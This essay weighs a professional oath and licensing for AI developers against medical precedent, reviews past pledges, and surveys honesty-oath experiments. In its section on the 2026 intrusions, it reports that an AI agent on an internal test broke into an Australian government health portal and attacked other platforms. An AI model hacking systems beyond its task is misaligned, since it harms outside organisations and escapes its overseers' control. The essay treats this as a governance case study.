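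This is still true in 2026. Sharma points out that many engineers believe their work will benefit humanity, and she hopes to build a professional culture on that belief. But believing that AI will eventually benefit humanity doesn't give an engineer a duty to anyone in particular. It can even make engineers less cautious, since someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a strong reason to hurry.

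Medicine also has a long history of correcting itself. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt with professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to do patients good, and respect for patients' autonomy came later. Scandals often sped up such changes. The Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978. Mittelstadt saw no comparable turning points in AI. He also saw no shared culture, because developers come from many disciplines and build systems for anything from insurance to criminal sentencing.

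The argument that AI developers do work too varied for a shared oath is weaker for frontier developers than for the whole field. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and their technical staff do broadly similar work. They could agree with each other on what a careful training run looks like more easily than with someone who designs software for insurers. But they have no more history as a profession than the rest of the field, and whoever drafts an oath cannot create that history for them.

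Medicine also has practical ways of applying its principles. Doctors follow hospital policies, refer hard cases to ethics committees and compare them with earlier ones. They seldom reason directly from a principle such as "beneficence". Developers in 2019 had only words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which people with opposed politics could all endorse, and design methods that few had tried outside universities. Mittelstadt expected companies to drop ethics whenever it cost them money.

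This part of his argument is the most dated. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six obligations for AI companies that the Australian government was considering by November 2026, including keeping security controls in place throughout development, notifying the government rapidly of incidents and allowing independent evaluation of models. An engineer could tell whether her team was meeting these obligations, but not whether it "respects human dignity". However, the government had not yet made them law, and they would apply to companies rather than individuals.

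Mittelstadt's remaining point is about accountability. Patients can sue a doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Computing's professional bodies can only expel a member, who can still keep working. The 2022 paper *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* repeats the contrast and asks "on whom" anyone could impose standards in AI, since the field has no equivalent of the licensed practitioner. An oath only partly answers this, because it would list only the people willing to swear it, and they are unlikely to be the ones who most need oversight.

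Governments have started to hold AI companies more accountable, but individual engineers remain about as unaccountable as they were in 2019. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has promised an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and his government has told officials to explore a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

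Mittelstadt proposes licensing developers of high-risk AI, starting with systems such as police facial recognition. But he also warns that a focus on professional ethics conveniently draws attention to unethical individuals and away from the companies and business models that constrain them. If he is right, an oath taken only by engineers could make things slightly worse by letting a company point to its staff's good character when its own decisions are at fault.

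### Teams, rivals, secrets and machine-written code

Mittelstadt observes that large teams build AI systems and that people can rarely trace a fault to one member. Sharma answers with the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part he was not managing, assuming that the engineer in charge of it would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer answered for his own part of the work. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee disagreed, holding that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for the entire structure.

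Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, making whoever gives a product final approval responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the last attempts to make the model misbehave. This is the best available answer to the problem of many hands, and an oath could include it without waiting for a licensing law. It works less well for frontier models, because nobody can fully predict what a large model will do, whereas a structural engineer can check the drawings of a walkway.

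An oath binds only people, but AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. An oath that covers only what the oath-taker personally makes would therefore cover less of the work every year. The oath would also have to cover what people delegate and approve, including which tasks they give to AI agents, what access those agents have, and how anyone checks the results. A doctor who supervises juniors has similar responsibilities, but the juniors have usually taken an oath of their own, and they work slowly enough for the doctor to keep up.

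Competition also changes what a refusal achieves. A doctor who refuses to give a harmful treatment at least does not harm the patient herself, and the next doctor the patient sees will normally hold the same kind of licence. If an AI developer refuses to build a system, the only effect may be that someone else builds it. Sharma told Gosier that the United States will not slow down unless its rivals agree to do the same, because comparably powerful models are coming out of China. An engineer who believes that a more reckless company will win if hers stops could conclude that a promise to serve humanity obliges her to keep going, and her counterpart at the other company could reason the same way.

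A doctor keeps secrets to protect the patient, while an AI developer keeps them to protect the employer, often from outsiders who would want to know about a danger. Sharma notes that the American Medical Association condemns withholding new medical knowledge for personal gain, and that a later law stopped holders of patents on surgical procedures from asserting them against other doctors. Airlines also once hid their safety problems, but their professional associations now encourage them to share reports. She wants AI companies to share information about serious risks and promising precautions in the same way. Otherwise, a developer who takes the oath may have to choose between protecting the people it covers and honoring a confidentiality agreement.

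### Sharma's case for a licensed profession

Sharma would deal with most of these problems by making AI engineering a licensed profession. The American government would create a federal licensing body, since AI products cross state borders. Engineers who build commercial AI would need standardised training, including courses in safety, security and ethics, and would have to demonstrate competence before practising. The profession would then write detailed technical and ethical standards. Her model for this process is psychiatry's diagnostic manual, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing draft criteria and inviting public criticism. Disciplinary tribunals could fine, retrain, suspend or expel engineers who broke the rules.

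Licensing would also open engineers to malpractice claims from people their products harm. American courts generally do not judge unlicensed programmers by a professional standard. Sharma argues that such a standard would give careful engineers some protection, because a malpractice court defers to the "customary care" that the profession accepts. An engineer could hold a minority view on a disputed technical question without being negligent, as long as responsible experts supported that view.

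The most attractive part of the proposal is that it would let engineers refuse orders that violate professional standards. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would force her to commit malpractice. Similarly, if the profession decided that releasing highly capable models for anyone to download was against the public interest, Meta could not require its engineers to do it. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give them a financial reason not to give reckless orders. An engineer who left to start her own company would keep her licence.

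An oath alone doesn't stop a company from giving the work to someone else. If an engineer cites her oath and refuses to remove a safety check, her manager can assign the task to a colleague. If a licensing rule forbids the change, the colleague has to refuse too, as does any licensed engineer the company might hire instead. The company could still retaliate against her, and protecting her would be a matter for employment law. But she would no longer have to resign to keep her promise or make her objection count.

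Customary care protects whatever the profession normally does, a drawback that Sharma underrates, and in frontier AI a few competing companies set what is normal. After the Australian intrusion, Walsh told Information Age that a company can prevent such hacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet, and called proper oversight of agents with internet access "AI agent governance 101". In an ordinary negligence case, a jury could agree with him. But in a malpractice case, if all the leading companies let their test agents online with light supervision, the court would have to give weight to that custom, and the engineers might well win.

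### Objections to licensing, and Sharma's answers

One objection is that nobody knows who counts as an AI engineer. Sharma would let the licensing board define the term, so that the definition could change over time, much as nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors once did. She is sure that training a model counts, but unsure about compiling its data or testing it. She would exempt academic researchers, open-source contributors and engineers exploring new technology in laboratories because, she argues, a scientist studying a new treatment isn't practising medicine. She accepts that other rules for research may be justified.

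The events of 2026 make that exemption hard to defend. OpenAI said in its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models had entered the government websites "during internal training and evaluation". On a natural reading, Sharma's licence would not have covered the people running those tests, because they were not yet building anything for the public. Her rule about final approval would not have helped either, since nobody had approved a product. An AI agent with internet access can do damage from inside the laboratory, whereas a new drug can't harm anyone until someone takes it. A licence or an oath for frontier developers would therefore have to apply from the start of model training.

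Critics also say that the field is too young to have standards and that licensing would discourage innovation. Sharma disagrees that the field is too young, and adds that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. Every profession has incomplete rules, and a minimum standard is still useful. On innovation, she separates discovery from commercialisation, and accepts that fewer products may reach the market as long as research stays free. This is a good answer for a diagnostic app, but it depends on research itself being safe.

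Foreign developers are a harder problem. An American licence would not bind an engineer in Beijing, and Sharma's remarks to Gosier imply that only a multilateral agreement could slow development everywhere. Developers who publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a different problem. Her Meta example shows that a profession could forbid its members to publish such a model, but her exemption for open-source communities would leave their volunteers free to build one. Once the weights are public, licensing cannot undo their release. An oath would work better across borders than a licence because an engineer in any country can take it, as doctors do, but it would apply only to those who agreed to swear it.

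Sharma takes most seriously the objection that professions capture their regulators. A board run by practitioners may lower standards, ignore offenders, or shut out competitors to keep fees high. In the United States, cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, which is difficult to explain by the risks of cosmetology. Sharma replies that bad licensing schemes are not a reason to reject all licensing, and proposes several safeguards. The government would fund the board properly and open its disciplinary process to the public. At least half the board's members would not be practising AI engineers, and a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards. Licensing boards can also face antitrust claims when the state does not actively supervise them, as the Supreme Court held in 2015.

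These safeguards are meant to stop a profession from protecting its own members. In frontier AI, the more likely danger is that employers will capture the profession. Much of the relevant expertise sits inside a few companies, and detailed standards could suit the firms that helped write them while burdening new ones. Sharma disagrees, arguing that a portable licence would help engineers leave and compete. That may be true for small products, but licensed engineers would still have to pay for the computing power that a frontier model needs.

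### The 2026 intrusions as a possible trigger

The World Medical Association wrote its pledge after the Nuremberg court had identified those responsible and published its reasons. In AI, the events of 2026 come closest to a scandal that could prompt a similar pledge.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was working on an internal test that asked for figures on Australia's spending on medicines. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and gained high-level access, which let it write files to the server, according to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the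 first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's agents also attacked several other platforms during tests in July, and the company later notified dozens of third parties. Gosier also mentions a reported attempt on the US Education Department's website to gather data from its civil rights office.

In response, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before an Australian parliamentary committee in October, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review.

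The case, though, is a poor counterpart to Nuremberg in almost every respect. Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy. He had said in September that the agent reached nonpublic as well as public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*, but OpenAI described the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the government found no evidence that patient records were involved. OpenAI will face no criminal penalties. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent, which leaves a prosecutor to prove the fault of a person or company that may not have foreseen what the agent would do. No individual has become publicly associated with the failure. The Australian government published the review's recommendations but not its findings,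 so anyone drafting an oath in response would have far less to work from than the doctors had.

The cases also differ in intent. The Nazi doctors meant to do what they did, so a promise not to do such things at least addresses the wrong, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agent to break in. The clearest human failing came afterwards, when thirty days passed between discovering the intrusion and telling the Australians. People knew what had happened, and somebody could have insisted on a warning. An oath could plausibly matter at such a moment, though this is a modest lesson compared with those of 1947.

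Other incidents fit no better. Sharma begins her article with the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out to diagnose or predict COVID-19. One review of 62 of them found none fit for clinical use, although hospitals had already started using some such tools. Patients may well have been harmed, but it is hard to identify particular victims or culprits. She also cites people who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Those victims are identifiable, but the obvious defendant is a company.

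A profession may not need an atrocity to change its mind, however. Sharma told Fordham that doctors lobbied to get rid of licensing until patients began suing them in large numbers, and then lobbied to bring it back. She expects something similar once the public turns against AI, which is her answer to people who say that engineers with libertarian instincts would never accept a licence. But patients sued doctors personally, whereas people harmed by AI mostly sue companies, and courts will not hear a malpractice claim against an engineer who has no professional licence. AI engineers are therefore unlikely to face the same pressure until they are already licensed.

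## Writing the clauses of the oath

Anyone drafting an AI developers' oath can borrow from many earlier ones. *Ethical Challenges of Medicine and Health on the Internet* cites a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that found 15 or 16 oaths for scientists or engineers, some in use and some only proposed. People have since written several more for AI. Most are hard to break because they seldom name an act that the oath-taker must refuse.

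### The texts that already exist

Joseph Rotblat, a nuclear physicist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, wanted science students to take a pledge when they graduated. He expected it to have at least symbolic value and hoped it would make young scientists think about wider issues. He presented the idea at a world conference on science in Hungary in 1999. According to Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999), scientists from around the world then contacted him, and he talked informally with members of the Royal Society. The wording he backed came from the student wing of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons.

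The "Never Again" pledge began in November 2016 at a meeting of technology workers in San Francisco. Donald Trump, who had just won the American presidential election, had promised a database to monitor Muslims. Leigh Honeywell, a security manager at Slack, left the meeting wondering how workers could influence their own companies, according to the American Civil Liberties Union. She and her co-organisers then drafted a pledge to refuse to help build such a database or deport immigrants.

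Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, based his 2018 oath on a modern Hippocratic Oath that Louis Lasagna of Tufts University wrote in 1964. The technology lawyer John Frank Weaver (2020), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, reprinted Etzioni's text, complained that its medical origins still showed, and wrote ten promises of his own. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, proposed a "Hinton Oath" in *Time* in 2025, named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Slovenian computer scientist Matjaž Gams (2025), in *The Oath of Researchers and Developers*, published seven promises, each with an explanation and examples.

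| Text | What it rules out | Whom it protects | Who has taken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student Pugwash pledge, backed by Rotblat in 1999 | Using one's education for a purpose intended to do harm | Human beings and the environment | People who sign up through Pugwash groups |
| Never Again pledge, 2016 | Databases that let the US government target people by race, religion or national origin, and help with mass deportation | Muslim Americans, immigrants and others under threat from those policies | Nearly 3,000 technology workers |
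| Etzioni's oath, 2018 | Playing God, or letting technology do so | Humanity, and people whose data or lives AI affects | No reported takers |
| Weaver's oath, 2020 | Using personal information without consent | People affected by the developer's work | No reported takers |
| Suskind's Hinton Oath, 2025 | Tools beyond human control, and systems designed to deceive | People in general | No reported takers |
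| Gams's oath, 2025 | Falsified research and, in the explanations, fully autonomous weapons for use on people | Humanity, and scientists under unjust attack | No reported takers |

Suskind calls her text a starting place for people who know the field better. She compares it with four lines that she says medical graduates vow in the Hippocratic Oath, but two of them come from Lasagna's 1964 version. A third, on the patient's "autonomy and dignity", matches wording that the World Medical Association (2017) added to its pledge eight years before she wrote. Much of the wording that people think is ancient is recent, so the drafters of an AI oath needn't feel bound by it.

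Etzioni's text has had some influence. The Academy.ai, a school in Barcelona, requires its AI students to sign an ethical contract with several lines that closely resemble his. This is the closest any of these AI texts has come to regular use.

### Abstract values and specific prohibitions

The Oxford oath is the most abstract of the recent texts. Its drafters met at a workshop in September 2025, described in OCTAI's *Looking Ahead* (2025). The public draft has nine commitments to values such as humility, restraint and the common good, and none begins "I will not". The promise to make one's work "governable" comes closest to something a colleague could check, but an engineer who built an autonomous weapon with a reliable off switch could claim to have kept it.

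Vague clauses have a good defence. The Declaration of Geneva requires only "the utmost respect for human life" because a more definite clause, such as a ban on abortion or assisted suicide, would not win a majority, and a pledge meant to express every doctor's attitude can demand no more. AI developers also disagree about military work and about publishing models for anyone to download. If the whole field had to vote on an oath, its drafters would probably end up with a clause as general as "respect for humanity".

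A pledge for volunteers, however, doesn't need majority support. Never Again had about 60 signatures on the day it appeared. A magazine story on Magzter (2018) reports that it had 2,843 when it closed, with signers at Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. D'Agostino reports that 3,806 individuals and 274 organisations had signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons by June 2022. The open letter that accompanies the Oxford oath commits its supporters to much less, yet OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* lists 97 confirmed signatories. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Never Again followed the shock of an election and the weapons pledge had been collecting names for longer. Still, a definite prohibition clearly doesn't have to deter people from signing.

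The organisers of Never Again deliberately made their pledge specific. In neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers*, they write that empty gestures can keep people from taking real action, so they promised particular acts and checked the signatures by hand. They also believed that people are more likely to act on a private decision once they make it public, a claim that experiments can test.

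Choosing between a vague oath and a specific one is partly choosing between one oath for everybody and several for those willing to take them. Nikolaos Siafakas proposed an oath in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021). He told D'Agostino that a single universal text would be much better than a variety because it would make the field's values more uniform. Spiros Margaris, a venture capitalist, told her that people should write as many oaths as they like. Siafakas is right that a common text helps build a common culture. But his draft bans any use of AI to develop lethal weapons, so it could hardly become universal, since it would exclude everyone in the defence industry.

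Specific clauses can also cause problems. Weaver's developers promise to understand how their work functions "in all ways" and to be able to explain any particular output. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so frontier developers would break the oath as soon as they started work. Suskind doesn't mention that her promise not to create tools that "cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed" appears to forbid open-weight models altogether, since nobody can reverse their release. Some oath-takers would welcome that ban, but others would be appalled to learn they had sworn to it. Drafters should work out such consequences before anyone takes the oath.

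Gams tries to combine both approaches by keeping the promises short and putting the detail in a commentary. This works well for weapons. The promise is to minimise harm, and the commentary adds that military work is acceptable unless the harm clearly outweighs the benefit, but that nobody should give AI a decisive role in using nuclear bombs. The commentary also includes Gams's opinions on gender identity and on an editor of *Scientific American* who resigned after an American election. A developer could accept all seven promises and still refuse the oath because of these opinions.

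Specific promises can be short. VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath* suggested "don't make AI that kills people", which is easy to understand, although an engineer who builds missile defences would dispute it. L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026) for a list of AI rules that anyone could memorise, because few people read long safety frameworks and terms of service. An oath has the same advantage over a code, provided its few sentences commit people to something.

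### The people to whom developers owe a duty

In 2004 Phillip Laplante, a professor of software engineering, adapted the nurses' Nightingale Pledge for programmers. Weaver reprints his version, in which programmers promise to do no harm "to the software entrusted to me" and to devote themselves to "the welfare of the project". Laplante seems to have replaced the patient with the software. He also included a general vow to abstain from whatever is "deleterious and mischievous", but without that vow a programmer could keep the oath while building harmful software, as long as she maintained it well.

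Users are a more sensible choice and are easy to identify, but a duty owed only to them would be dangerous in frontier AI, because some users want help hurting other people. Weaver's phrase, the people "who my work will impact", includes bystanders, which makes it similar to the accountant's duty to outsiders who rely on the accounts.

Most of the other drafters chose humanity. The Academy.ai's students promise to benefit it "at all costs", which, taken literally, would let them sacrifice particular people for the general good. A promise to benefit humanity also gives little guidance when people disagree about what would help. The biologist Lewis Wolpert raised this difficulty in his reply to Rotblat, which the Nobel Prize website published in 2002. He thought that the Pugwash pledge would keep scientists out of all defence work, and he imagined Western scientists refusing to build the atom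 bomb while German scientists built it and Germany won the war. He suggested that nobody would then have praised the refusers for their lofty position. Engineers who fear a reckless competitor make the same argument today.

Never Again avoids the problem by naming the people at risk. A Muslim American could read the pledge and know exactly what its signers had promised her. But it protects almost nobody from any other danger. For a general AI oath, "people whom my work could foreseeably harm" is probably the best compromise, with particular groups or dangers added where the drafters already know of them.

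### Refusal, reporting and resignation

People can promise only their own conduct, a limit that Etzioni overlooked in his oath. Anyone who takes it says "My AI will prevent harm whenever it can" and promises that the AI will seek to collaborate with people. Developers cannot guarantee how a frontier model will behave, but they can promise to test it, to limit its access to other systems, and to stop a run that goes wrong.

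Absolute duties to prevent harm raise a similar difficulty. A developer can always keep a promise not to do something, if necessary by doing nothing. Siafakas goes further by having AI scientists promise to take "all necessary steps" to prevent corrupt practices and misconduct, "even if my life is in danger". Doctors who took the 1948 oath also promised to resist threats, but only by refusing to misuse their own knowledge. Siafakas would have a junior researcher risk her life to stop other people's misconduct. Few people could keep such a promise, and those who took it seriously might be the least willing to make it.

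Never Again handles this better than any of the other texts because it sets out a signer's duties in stages. According to The Living Library's *neveragain.tech*, which reproduces the commitments, signers who discover a misuse of data first work with colleagues and leaders to correct it. If that fails, they speak out publicly and blow the whistle responsibly, without endangering users. Signers with enough authority use every available legal defence to stop the practice, and those without it resign if their employer forces them to take part. Executives and junior staff can therefore take the same pledge but have different duties under it, which suits an AI company, where most employees cannot stop a release on their own.

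Resignation is a poor final step, though, because the company loses a conscientious employee and the project may be left to people with fewer doubts. Never Again also made refusal and reporting part of a collective effort. The organisers wanted signers to find each other and hold each other to account. Within days, Apple, Google and Uber all said they would not help build a Muslim registry. The ACLU credits the activism for this, but it had hired Honeywell by the time it published that account, and the companies were also under wider public pressure, so it is uncertain how much the pledge itself contributed.

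The AI texts offer little guidance to an engineer who receives a bad order. The Academy.ai's students promise to "disobey unjust requests", with no explanation of what makes a request unjust. The Oxford letter, which is also the preamble to the oath, has its supporters "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" and acknowledges that some people have much less freedom than others to speak out. This is humane, but a frightened employee could satisfy it by staying silent. Weaver and Suskind have no clause on orders. Gams has developers challenge a colleague's serious misconduct even at some personal sacrifice. He also wants them to exclude people who break the oath from scientific ranks and, in extreme cases, from all positions. Much of his commentary is contentious, and people could easily use such a clause against opponents in disputes unrelated to safety.

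Drafters also have to decide whether an employer may demand the oath. Weaver would have companies require it of new staff and put it in the employee handbook. Handbook terms usually become conditions of employment, so the oath would be legally binding between employee and employer. But this would leave enforcement to the employer, who is often the one giving the order that the employee ought to refuse. A compulsory pledge is also hard to reconcile with the Declaration of Geneva's closing promise, which doctors make "freely". In 1970 the physicist Charles Schwartz required his students at Berkeley to affirm that science should enhance life and not harm people. UC Davis' *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers* records that the chancellor formally reprimanded him for it. The Never Again organisers urged supporters not to press anyone to sign, since signers could lose their jobs or face harassment.

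### A fixed list or an outside standard

Some drafters list everything they want to forbid. Siafakas names nuclear, biological, chemical and autonomous weapons, data poisoning, cyberwar and malicious genetic alterations, and adds a promise to use AI for space travel. The list reflects a doctor's worries in 2021 and omits AI agents that break into other people's computers during a test. The closest item is a ban on cyberwar "against humanity", which would not cover the OpenAI case because nobody at the company was waging war on Australia.

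A pledge promoted by several American peace and environmental groups shows how to write a better list. It names only weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery, but it covers every stage from design to use, as well as research that signers "have reason to believe" others will use for such weapons. That phrase extends the ban to people who supply a component and prefer not to know where it goes. It would be useful in an oath for AI developers, because most of them work on general-purpose systems and can honestly say that they intend no harm.

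An oath can instead refer to rules that somebody else maintains. The WMA's current pledge does this twice, with "good medical practice" and with human rights. AI developers have much less to refer to. Weaver liked Laplante's promise to maintain and raise "the standard of my profession", but said that somebody would need to define it. An oath could refer to the standards that Sharma wants licensed engineers to write. Until those exist, a promise to follow best practice in AI mostly means doing what the leading companies already do.

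On 6 October 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights, as the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* reports. It did so without a vote. Such agreement gives a text some authority, but it may also require wording that every government can accept, so the resolution may not give the drafters of an oath much detail.

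An outside standard also answers one of Wolpert's objections. He believed that scientists, or any group of experts, should not make ethical decisions for the public on their own, and that elected representatives should decide how society uses knowledge. A developer who refuses to violate a treaty that her government has signed isn't imposing her own morality on anyone, though she might be if she based her refusal on Siafakas's list.

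### One promise in three forms

In the 1948 Declaration of Geneva, doctors promise not to use their medical knowledge "contrary to the laws of humanity", even under threat. The table adapts that promise for AI as a general principle, a named threshold and a reference to an outside standard. The wording is an illustration, and nobody has proposed or adopted it. "Knowledge or authority" replaces "medical knowledge" because an executive can order something harmful without understanding the technology.

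| Form | Illustrative wording | Order to release a model early | Disputed but lawful surveillance contract | Danger the drafters did not foresee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principle | "Even under threat, I will not use my knowledge or authority against humanity." | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Applies once somebody recognises the danger |
| Named threshold | "Even under threat, I will not help to release a model before its announced safety tests are complete." | Refuse | No guidance | No guidance |
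| Outside standard | "Even under threat, I will not use my knowledge or authority to violate international human rights law." | Rarely applies | Supplies a test, which may be hard to apply | Applies only where existing law does |

Suppose a company has announced twelve safety tests for a new model and finished nine. A rival has just launched a competing product, and an executive orders the model's release on Friday. Under the general principle, the executive can point to the patients and researchers the model would help, and an engineer can point to the people an incompletely tested model might hurt. Both can sincerely claim to be acting for humanity's benefit. The human rights clause is no more useful unless the finished tests already indicate a likely violation.

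Under the threshold, the engineer must refuse because three tests are missing. She doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, which greatly helps a junior employee arguing with a senior one. But the company wrote the list of tests, and next time it could announce only nine, or call the launch a "limited preview". A better threshold would name a minimum set of tests that the company cannot change by itself, and would define release as giving access to anyone outside the company.

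Suppose a government agency wants the company's model to combine street-camera footage with phone records and track people who may have overstayed their visas. The company's lawyers have confirmed national law allows it, civil liberties groups are suing, and the staff are divided. The model passed all its safety tests months ago, so the threshold has no bearing on the contract. Under the general principle, supporters of the contract can invoke public safety as easily as opponents can invoke freedom.

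A more suitable threshold would help, such as the Never Again pledge's ban on databases that target people by race, religion or national origin. But the agency could reply that it selects people by visa status, and a signer would then have to rely on the pledge's broader refusal to assist mass deportations. A threshold's usefulness depends on how well its author anticipated later cases.

The human rights clause works best in this case. International law prohibits arbitrary as well as unlawful interference with privacy, so approval from the company's lawyers doesn't settle the matter. The engineer can ask whether the tracking is necessary, whether it is proportionate to its aim, and whether people can challenge a mistake. Experts may still disagree about the answers, and a court may take years to rule, but she and her manager are at least arguing about the same questions. If the clause had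 referred to "applicable law" instead, it would have given her no ground to refuse, because the contract is lawful. It would also have let a government change what developers had sworn to do by changing the law.

The Australian break-in is a real example of an unforeseen danger that drafters could reasonably have left out a year earlier. The threshold would not have applied, because the agent was in an internal test and was not being released. The human rights clause would not clearly have covered the theft of aggregate health statistics, which is mainly a matter for laws against computer intrusion.

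The general principle is broad enough to cover the break-in, but it would not have prevented it, because the people running the test didn't know what the agent was about to do. The principle could have guided them afterwards, since a team that learned of the break-in and kept giving its agents the same access would have had trouble reconciling this with a promise not to act against humanity.

The named threshold therefore ages worst. It was the only form that settled the order for an early release, but it failed as soon as the danger moved from release to testing. An outdated threshold can also do harm, because developers who have followed it to the letter may feel they have done their duty. Its one merit is that everybody can see when it is out of date, whereas a general principle can keep the same words for decades while people quietly change what they mean by them. An outside standard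 stays current if its owners keep revising it, but the oath-takers cannot control whether they do.

A drafter could combine the three forms and still keep the pledge short. But none of them deals with OpenAI's delay in telling the Australians, which calls for a promise to report. For example, the oath could say, "If I learn that our systems have harmed outsiders, I will make sure they know." This promise would have applied in August 2026 even if its drafters had never imagined an AI agent, because it depends on somebody discovering the harm, whether or not the drafters predicted it. Wolpert rejected Rotblat's oath but thought that scientists had a special duty to put their work and its possible applications before the public, so even a critic of oaths might accept such a promise. It would be stronger with a deadline, say 72 hours. A deadline is a threshold too, but it should go out of date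 slowly, since the people affected will need a prompt warning however the technology changes.

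## Evidence on whether oaths change behaviour

Whether an oath should name particular acts or general values is partly an empirical question, because researchers can measure which promises people keep. They have mostly tested promises to be honest about small sums of money. These oaths usually made people slightly more honest, and the specific ones seem to have worked best.

### The test of 21 honesty oaths

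*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) reports the largest experiment, which tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. The team chose 20 of the oaths from 98 ideas suggested by researchers in the field, keeping those that looked most effective and practical. It added a plain oath, "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study", and a group that took no oath.

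In a timed online task, participants sorted numbers into odd and even and earned a penny for each second left over, or 49 pence on average. They then reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax on the reported amount, with the proceeds going to the Red Cross. There was no penalty for lying, so someone who had earned £1 kept 65 pence by reporting it truthfully and the whole pound by reporting nothing.

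The people who took an oath declared 86.2% of their income on average, against 82.3% in the group without one. That gap of 3.9 percentage points is small compared with the differences between individuals, at 0.09 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people vary). Results varied a good deal between wordings of the oath. The team's preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives the result for each wording, and the table shows some of them.

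| What the oath added to the promise of honesty | Average share of income declared | People who under-reported | Reliably better than no oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No oath) | 82.3% | 31.3% | |
| Nothing (the plain oath) | 85.0% | 27.5% | No |
| The specific act: reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% | Yes |
| A statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% | Yes |
| A warning that dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | Yes |
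| "Upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | No |
| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% | No |
| A wish to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% | No |

Ten of the 21 oaths worked better than having no oath, after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. The most effective oath named the act and nearly halved the tax lost to cheating, from 21.9% to 11.6%. Using a statistical model, the team estimated its benefit at 8.5 percentage points, or 7.4 after adjusting for the luck that usually helps the top performer.

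No wording reliably beat the plain oath, however. Content did matter, since the seven-point gap between the best and worst wordings is unlikely to be due to chance with about a thousand people in each group. Drafters also have little reason to trust their instincts about which words will move people, because the researchers' own forecasts of how the oaths would rank had almost no relation to the results. An oath written by ChatGPT scored higher than most of those the experts wrote.

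Doctors take the Declaration of Geneva on their honour, and the appeal to honour was among the weaker wordings tested. Timing is a bigger worry, because a doctor may recite a pledge once and then practise for forty years, and Zickfeld and colleagues say their experiment can't show how long an oath's effect lasts. Participants who took an oath just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, while those who took one before the sorting task, which lasted two minutes at most, declared 85.0%. Zickfeld and colleagues considered this difference too small to be important.

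### Software developers and the ACM code

A much smaller experiment studied engineers, the group an AI developers' oath would have to influence. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, such as how much user data to collect, and chose one of two actions or "unsure".

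The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for students or professionals. In a dilemma that resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not were willing to write software that cheats an official test.

This result is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. By a rough calculation, an experiment with about fifty people per group could detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more, and even the most effective of Zickfeld's oaths reduced the share of people who cheated by only 13 points. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal rather than with no appeal at all. McNamara and colleagues measured only what people said they would do, and they mention earlier studies in other fields with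 mixed results. Several found that codes reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect. Most importantly, participants read somebody else's rules without promising anything. The experiment also concerned ordinary software in 2018, which leaves open how the staff of a frontier AI company would respond.

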